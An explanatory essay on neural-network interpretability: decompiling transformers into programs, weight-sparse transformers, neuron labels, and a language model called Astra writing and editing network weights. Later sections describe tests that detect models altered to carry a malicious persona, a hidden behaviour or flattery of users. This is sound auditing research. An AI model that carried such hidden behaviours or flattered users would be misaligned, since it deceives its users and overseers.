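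The program for brackets explains a less obvious feature. The network reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and outputs which symbols could come next. For this it needs the current depth, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. But equal attention gives only shares of the input, not counts. The program solves this by comparing the shares with that of the start marker, which always appears exactly once. Another opening bracket is possible only if

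share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker.

After four opening brackets, the input has five tokens including the start marker. Both sides are then 4/5, so the network doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket. After three opening brackets and a closing one, the left side is 2/5 and the right side is still 4/5, so the network allows another opening bracket. Someone who looked only at the weights might wonder why the start marker matters so much. The program gives a reason, which the tests of prediction and intervention alone would not require.

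### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected the networks that worked on the longer inputs to be the ones they could decompile, because earlier research had suggested that transformers generalize to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Decompiled among the rest |
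|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and checking whether the number of ones is even. Some of these networks had not learned the task at the lengths they trained on, so unsurprisingly they had no neat program.

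Two networks that learned the same task make a fairer comparison. Both copied lists of different numbers perfectly up to length 50. The first, with two layers of one head each, was still 99.1% accurate on the longest lists, and the researchers could decompile it. The second, with four layers of four heads each, copied 8.3% of lists correctly at lengths from 51 to 100 and none beyond that, and the researchers could not decompile it.

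This test may be unfair to the second network, because its program would have to reproduce its errors on long lists. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and tried to match them only on inputs up to length 50. Decompilation now looked possible for three of them but still failed for the other three. Those three do the task almost perfectly at familiar lengths, apparently by a method the researchers could not reduce to a short program.

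Failure to decompile a network does not prove that there is no short program for its task. The researchers decompiled networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not the network for depth 3, even though that network handled long inputs perfectly. The task at depth 3 clearly has a similar program. The method failed because the network's behaviour changed when constants replaced the divisors in its layer normalisation.

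The link between being decompilable and handling longer inputs is also less consistent across repeated training runs. On one copying task, all ten networks handled long inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that combined three counting problems, two of ten networks could be decompiled even though none handled long inputs well. The overall pattern is still strong, so engineers have a practical reason to care about short programs, because a network that has one is more likely to work on inputs unlike those it trained on.

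### Replacing a network or explaining it

A program's purpose determines how much it matters that it matches only 90% or 95% of a network's answers. Tegmark and Omohundro want to run the code instead of the network, so the code only has to do the task, and disagreements with the network may even be improvements. Users of the binary adder, for example, need only the proof about it, whatever the original network did.

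But a programmer could have written the adder, or the three lines that find the most frequent letter, without training a network. Extraction would be more valuable for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Some of these, such as finding a faster way to sort, have a clear specification, and the plan could work well for them. Nobody knows how to write a specification for translation or conversation, so even if someone extracted the code, they would have nothing to prove it correct against.

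The mismatches matter much more if the network stays in use and the program is meant to explain it. A program that agrees with the network on 95% of inputs is a good guide to the network's usual behaviour. But a proof about the program does not carry over to the network, and the other 5% could include the inputs people worry about most. The proofs by Gross and colleagues were weaker than the one for the adder, but they applied to the trained networks themselves.

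Huang and colleagues doubt that whole language models have short programs, because the training text is so varied. Critics make a similar argument, that the difficulty lies in the subject matter and would remain if the form changed. Huang and colleagues think a language model may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads in real models are some evidence for this. Looking for such programs would first require extending their method, because it assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions and most current language models use other schemes.

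## Sparse transformers: training networks whose weights can be read

Methods that turn a network into code start after training, when the information is already spread over many weights. The alternative is to change the training. If a network can learn from data and still end up with readable weights, then the usual opacity comes from how engineers train networks, not from learning itself. Friedman and colleagues restricted their networks tightly enough to convert them into Python, but the networks lost a lot of accuracy on harder tasks. Researchers at OpenAI have tried a looser restriction that mainly limits how many connections a network can have.

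### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each *neuron*, or unit in an MLP, therefore reads from and writes to almost every number in the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

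Spreading information out uses up many of the few weights the limit allows. A neuron that writes a concept into 50 numbers of the residual stream needs 50 weights, and any later neuron that reads the concept back may need 50 more. The network therefore does better when a concept has one or two numbers of its own.

To see whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. That part had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

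### Closing a string

In Python, a piece of text can start with a single or a double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. The circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. For the unfinished line `print('hello`, with values simplified to 1, 0 and −1, they give:

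| Token | print | (' | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a quotation mark? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which kind? | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first row determines where a later attention head attends, and the second row determines what it copies. At "hello", the head attends mostly to the token with the quotation mark and copies the −1, which makes a single mark the more likely next token. If the line had started with a double mark, the head would have copied a 1 and made a double mark more likely.

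The model does the task nearly perfectly with only this circuit. When the researchers disabled the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell sharply. Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Predicting a mistake

Another task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One neuron-like channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average is above a threshold.

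The model averages opening brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, and Gao and colleagues realised that this would cause errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which falls below that threshold. The model should therefore close a long nested list with too few brackets, and it did, even with the whole network running. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. The network for nested brackets that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids the error on long lists by comparing the brackets with the start marker, whose share of the input shrinks at the same rate as theirs when the input gets longer.

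The circuit clearly passes the test of prediction, because it revealed failures that nobody had looked for. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a sparse model can be informative about networks that nobody can read directly.

The researchers spent about a day on this account, and about a day on each of the other two circuits they interpreted by hand. The account is simplified, and what it leaves out includes 48 neurons and 11 attention channels, with 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

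### The price of readable weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a better model. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

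They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with *bridges* that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they gave both models a string that started with a double quotation mark, changed the "which kind?" value in the sparse model, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line starting with "return" like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect.

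Learned networks therefore do not have to be opaque, at least when they are small. So far, though, the networks that learn efficiently have been hard to read.

### Readable circuits that are wrong

Cutting a circuit out of a network can also change how it works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. Drori then used the circuits to predict what the full models would do.

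One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because it refers to Leo. The two names had different genders in all the sentences used to find the circuit, so two rules worked equally well, "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second name". If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori searched for a circuit 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 searches found one that did well on the original sentences. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched, because they used the second rule.

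Individual neurons could also change roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. The search also found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task. Given a sentence such as "when Leo smiled, he", the circuit had to output "is" instead of the final pronoun if the name was male and "when" if it was female. It was more than 95% accurate. The method can apparently build a circuit from a network's parts even if the network doesn't use them that way.

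Drori set the disabled parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but it would have produced circuits of about 100 parts for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. It also matters less for the bracket circuit, because predictions based on that circuit held in the full model.

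### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying individual weights instead of looking for circuits. They asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally handles.

They first set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. For one weight, the chosen function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

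To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned "true". *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this undoes. *Inverse* is the share undone by restoring the weight only in all the other places. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

If restoring the weight in the chosen places undoes 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 15%, the score is 0.85, the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75. A function that was always true would score 1 without explaining anything, so a function may pick out at most half of the text.

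The researchers then scored each winning function on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a high average that was unlikely to be due to chance. The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled:

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
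| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strictest test's results. The choice of language model changed the figures by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

The gap between sparse and dense models exists partly because a single weight in a dense model has very little effect on its predictions. None of the weights sampled from Pythia, a dense model, had a large effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test.

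Descriptions of a neuron's weights can also add detail to the description of the neuron. In the model trained on code, one neuron is active for numbers, and the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some weights that respond to "said" and "whispered" and others that suppress it for "thought" and "believed".

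Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The functions also use only a few neighbouring tokens, so they can't detect something like "mentions of a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with functions limited to the current token, and 0.83 with functions that could use tokens up to eight positions back. Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have simple roles that the functions could not express.

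The researchers conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this counts the zeros, which make up 98% or 99% of the total. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. The zeros do provide a small guarantee that dense networks lack, because if a neuron has only nine nonzero inputs, a reader can be certain that nothing else affects it directly.

### Are ordinary networks readable after all?

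Sparse training would be unnecessary if ordinary networks were already readable. Most researchers had thought they were not, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons, much as flags shared dimensions in the compressed Tracr network.

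In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

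Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

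Cammarata believes most apparent mixtures come from neurons that extend their range during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The combination looks arbitrary in the finished network, but the neuron's training history explains it. This partly answers the test of reason, which trained networks usually fail.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report further measurements from the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the network caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then described each neuron's behaviour. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with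 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about the right subject. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied neurons through their outputs. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which used it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

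One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, though it seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged only by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

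This is evidence against the idea that neurons routinely combine unrelated concepts. If a neuron did, its fixed list would add both concepts every time it was active, even if only one was relevant. But the J-lens finds concepts that have words, so it could miss anything a neuron adds that has no word.

Superposition could still exist in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their outputs have to overlap even if each neuron responds to only one concept. Conversely, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network might have no more concepts than neurons but store each concept as a combination of neurons, as in the rotated version of Tracr's letter-counting network. So neither Cammarata's figure nor the Anthropic result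 settles whether networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

### From labels to behaviour

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear label, a person would need to combine many labels to predict what a model will do. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised their model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. A person reading one label per second would need more than three days to read the labels relevant to a single token in the largest model.

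Researchers need fewer neurons to answer narrower questions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, as in "the keys are" and "the key is". They could also change a model's answer by altering small groups of neurons that represented an intermediate step in its reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can build an account of a behaviour from individual neurons, although Arora, Wu and colleagues chose the behaviour in advance.

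Labels also help with intervention. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Editing facts was harder because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were recognisably connected to the fact.

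Guarantees are further off. Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage for individual neurons, and the remaining errors could add up if someone replaced a whole layer in the same way. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with much smaller errors. testingthewaters (2026) raises another difficulty in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Interpretability was meant partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the prompts researchers use to study a network matter. A label based on ordinary text may be wrong for the unusual inputs that people worry about.

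The bracket circuit is a small example. Gao and colleagues labelled one of its numbers "nesting depth", and the label is accurate for ordinary lists. Someone who knew only the label would expect the model to close a long nested list correctly. To predict the model's mistake on such a list, they would also need to know that it calculates the depth as an average.

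## A Breakout player written weight by weight by a language model

Researchers found labels such as "nesting depth" only after training had set the weights. The description can come before the weights if whoever sets them has a purpose in mind for each one. In November 2026 a language model wrote a small game-playing network this way.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of a simple version of the video game Breakout and asked for the weights of a network that could play it. Astra returned all 20,486 weights in one reply. It could not run code, train the network or test it. Over 1,000 games the network averaged 517 points. The MIT researchers also trained a network of the same design by trial and error for 500 million steps, and it averaged 25 points.

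They call the method *weight-space programming*, because the language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights to match. Their post also describes experiments in which Astra read and edited trained networks. They concluded that models like Astra handle weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", and predicted that language models would soon take over optimising them. The critics who replied within days mostly accepted the results but disputed what they showed.

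### Six units and a paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at rows of bricks, and scores by knocking them out. In this version, the screen is a 10-by-10 grid. The network receives a separate grid of zeros and ones for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to recognise objects from an image.

The player's network has two hidden layers of 32 units each, but Astra made only 815 weights nonzero and used just six units in the first layer. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute in London, two of those six units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

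The prediction has to account for the ball bouncing off the walls. In a simplified example, the columns run from 0 to 9 and the ball is in column 7, five rows above the paddle, moving one row down and one column right at each step. It reaches column 9 after two steps, bounces, and moves three columns left in the remaining three steps, so it lands in column 6. If the paddle is in column 4, the network should move it right.

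The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, with a maximum of 1,000, which makes its units behave like switches. When an input that can only be 0 or 1 changes from 0 to 1, a weight of 500 raises the unit's total by 500, and the unit goes from fully off to fully on. In a network trained to play the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, the typical size is 0.08, and none is as large as 9.

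The trained network was probably a weak baseline. The institute's researchers point to an earlier study in which the same training method, carefully tuned, reached 679 points, though perhaps under different conditions. In two other games, Astra's networks scored 53 each time, while the trained networks scored 55 and 89. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noticed the lack of an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. When the institute's researchers asked language models for Python programs instead of weights, every model's programs scored higher than its networks.

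Maier's main objection is that Astra designed a program and then compiled it. Maier considers this a real ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. Results from earlier models support the claim that designing and compiling were separate steps. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model current in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 but a network that scored only about 31. Astra, released in September, wrote networks that kept half to two-thirds of its programs' scores. Models could therefore devise a good strategy before they could translate it into weights.

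### Repeating the experiment and reading the program back

The institute's researchers began their replication the day after the post appeared and spent three days on it. They asked Astra for three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. The original 517 was therefore not a fluke, although the third network did much worse. In the other two games, Astra averaged 66 instead of 53 at Asterix, but only 26 instead of 53 at Seaquest.

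Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To check, the researchers invented a mirror-image version of the game and an upside-down one. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 points on the mirror-image version and 0 on the upside-down one. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 points on both.

To test whether the network works as Astra described, the researchers gave the network's weights and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. They let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four.

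Both programs choose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, each program averages 502.9 points, the same as the network. The two models also gave the same explanation of what the six units are for, and it matches Astra's original design.

Neither model found any connection to the bricks. The network scores more than 500 points without using the bricks' positions, because it only has to keep the ball in play and the ball hits bricks anyway. A reader of the weights can predict that the network won't aim at the last few bricks, though someone who knew only that it plays Breakout well might expect it to. The reader can also guarantee that moving a brick won't change the network's next move if everything else on the board stays the same.

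The network's skill at Breakout does not explain why it was readable, because the same two models also decompiled three weaker Breakout networks, with scores of 336, 14 and 1, and reproduced the networks' mistakes in every state tested. The models could also decompile Astra's network when given no information about the game, and they inferred from the weights alone that the inputs form a 10-by-10 grid.

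The programs agree with Astra's network even on boards that could never occur in play, because its units always switch fully on or off. Opus 5.5 had written a similar network with weights of 3 and −3, but its units can end up partly on, so simple rules reproduce it exactly only on boards that can occur.

For its size, Astra's network is about as well understood as the ones Tracr compiles. Each unit has a known purpose, and two readers recovered the source program, which was never written down. Both readers had the weights, so their task was easier than rebuilding a hand-written network from text alone.

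### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this method because a few rules are enough to play it well. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that no such short set of rules could describe how to recognise everyday objects, and recognising handwritten digits may pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

The institute's researchers asked Astra for a network that recognizes the digits 0 to 9 in 28-by-28-pixel images. Astra again had one reply and no tools, and it could not see any of the images. Its three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% right, an average of about 50%, while guessing would get about 10%. A much simpler method, which averages the training images of each digit and picks the digit whose average is closest to the new image, gets 82%. A trained network of the same design as Astra's gets 97%.

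Astra used the same plan each time. The first layer detects ink in certain regions, strokes and the insides of loops, and the second compares the results with several imagined versions of each digit. This correctly identified 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of 9s. The plan is easy to follow, but it probably lacks detailed information about how people's handwriting varies, which even the crude averages contain.

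In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), the language model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote code to set the 5,994 weights of a different digit network. It could revise the code up to 50 times, but the rules banned automatic fitting and searching. After each attempt, Claude saw the network's error on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits the network had confused. In one run, the first version of the network misclassified 312 of the 915 fives as sixes. The final networks from three runs correctly classified 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of images that Claude had received no feedback about.

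Feedback explains only part of the improvement over Astra's 50%, because Claude's first attempt already got 71% of the training images right. Claude was a different model, it wrote code instead of bare numbers, and its network was *convolutional*, which means it applies the same small detectors all over the image. The score then rose by another 20 points. In each run, Claude used 22 to 27 of its 50 attempts to take measurements, and built its classifier from the results.

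A person can still name what the finished network looks for, such as loops, corners and the ends of strokes. Toumbourou compares these features to the ones that engineers designed by hand in the 1990s, before networks learned their own. But many of the exact numbers now depend on the training images. A feature's purpose explains why it is there, but not why its weight has that exact value. The same was true of the dose factor of 0.8 in Swartout's digitalis program.

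One of the MIT experiments tested the effect of feedback, using the same model and game throughout. Astra wrote two networks of 1.5 million weights each to play Go on a small board, using features such as whether a group of stones is about to be captured. The network that Astra could not run while designing it won 26% to 43% of games against a trained network of the same size. The one that Astra could run, in up to 50 batches, won 70% to 79%. Because Astra wrote only one network for each condition, some of the gap may be luck.

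### Reading weights that came from training

Takehi and colleagues also trained four networks to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They gave Astra each network's weights (17,253 numbers for Breakout) and asked which game it played. Astra was right about all four. In the institute's replication, both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to name three of the games, but that model was right in only 38% of 132 attempts at the institute.

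*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that the task is easier than it looks, because three lines of Python make the layout of each game visible. For each kind of object, every cell of the grid feeds into the first layer through 32 weights. The code takes the square root of the sum of their squares and colours the cell by the result. With only two weights, 0.3 and 0.4 would give 0.5, while 0.003 and 0.004 would give 0.005. In the Breakout network, the paddle shows up as a line along the bottom.

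This works because training doesn't change the weights for squares the paddle never visits, so they keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a map of where each object appeared. Astra's prompt also identified which grid held the player's piece and which held moving objects, targets or obstacles.

To see whether Astra could read more than a map, the institute's researchers trained networks on three games that had not been in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it and avoids the "do nothing"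 action.

In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger.

In the third game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In two of its three attempts, Astra mistook the targets for things to catch. In the other, it reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves its row yet both actions have strong weights of their own. It suggested, with 64% confidence, that they fire at targets above and below. This was the only clear case of an attempt going beyond the map.

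Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit when Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of image classifiers. One classifier sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard data set. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Claude recognised the data set and identified the two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped these four together, but it named them by the usual order, so it took output 2 for birds when it was now airplanes. Claude had worked out the grouping from the weights but recalled the names from memory. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once.

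Astra did better at finding mechanisms when it could use code. In three small language models, it identified every attention head that copies earlier text, with no false alarms, by multiplying weight matrices, a technique that human researchers had already published. In a reply listed in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Neel Nanda, who helped explain the modular-addition network, described the whole post as a cool paper that showed Astra doing "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky".

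### Picking out altered models

If a language model could read weights reliably, it could check other models for tampering without running them. The institute's researchers tested this by giving Astra two sets of weights as plain text and asking which set they had altered. Astra could read files but not run code. The *adapters* in the table are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves.

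| What the researchers had altered | Astra picked the right one |
|---|---|
| A small language model, throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A small language model, by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that gave a model a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden behaviour | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Someone who guessed would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, so the second result could easily be chance. Guessing would produce 23 or more out of 32 only about one time in a hundred, but the researchers used just four adapters for that test. The first case was probably the easiest because the two models came from separate training runs and differed in many ways.

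Astra never described what the alteration made a model do, even when it picked the right one. It could detect that something was unusual, which might help an auditor decide where to look, but it could not predict the behaviour that would worry the auditor.

Takehi and colleagues had a similar result with a model trained to flatter its users. Astra tried four times to pick it out from the weights and failed each time. Once Astra could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right three times out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

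### Stopping a model from going in circles

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, better at mathematics without training it. The model tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches its length limit. Astra could run code and test the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

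Takehi and colleagues acknowledged that the edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model new mathematics. When Astra tried to improve a model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that goes in circles. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, u, in which the stream shifts when the model loops.

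If w is the fixed list of numbers that a neuron adds to the stream when it is active, and a is the amount by which w points along u, Astra's edit is

w ← w − 6au.

Before the edit, a neuron with a = 0.5 pushed the stream towards looping by 0.5 for each unit of activity. The edit changes this to 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the neuron now pushes the stream away from looping. Astra edited 64 neurons in each of two layers, and each neuron's list has 1,024 numbers, which accounts for the 131,072 weights.

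Astra found u in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the neurons and the factor of 6, mostly by trial and error. The original model got about 9% of practice problems right. Removing the part along u from every neuron in the two layers raised this to 33%, and reversing that part with increasing strength raised it to 48%. The final edit reached 55%. Editing along a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of u mattered. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the whole attempt took 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage.

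Barry noticed that the eight-hour search is a *linear program*, a problem of finding the best solution to a list of inequalities. Here the best solution is the smallest total change to the neurons that pushes the stream away from u on tokens where Qwen is looping and barely affects it on productive ones. Suppose two neurons have activities of 2 and 1 on a looping token and 0 and 1 on a productive token, and the looping token needs a push of −1. Changing the first neuron by −0.5 gives a push of −1 on the looping token and 0 on the productive one. Changing the second neuron would affect both tokens, so the solution leaves it unchanged.

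A computer solves the real problem in about a minute. Barry kept Astra's two layers and tested two versions. One used Astra's u, and the other used a direction from a simple repetition detector, with no language model involved. The percentages below come from Barry's own tests. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Version of Qwen | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
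|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | about 130,000 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | about 16,000 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | about 16,000 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

### Does a successful edit show understanding?

A linear program does as well as Astra with an eighth of the changes, without any understanding of loops. Barry had to know enough to set up the inequalities, and Astra's edit had already identified two suitable layers. Still, the result shows that choosing the neurons and the strength, which took Astra the longest, requires no insight into the model.

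Other repairs work too. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used ordinary training to adjust a small number of weights. The changes were concentrated in the first three layers, and adding three fixed vectors to the stream, whatever the text, could reproduce the effect of such an edit. With the same length limit as in the original experiment, Syed's strongest edits scored about 46% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 52%. Combining Astra's edit with a weaker version of Syed's gave 62%. Changing the weights may not even be necessary. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44% to 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default setting.

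When several unrelated repairs stop the same fault, the success of one doesn't show that it corrected the cause. Concluding that u represents looping is also risky. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction always represented one concept, adding more of it should only have strengthened the same effect.

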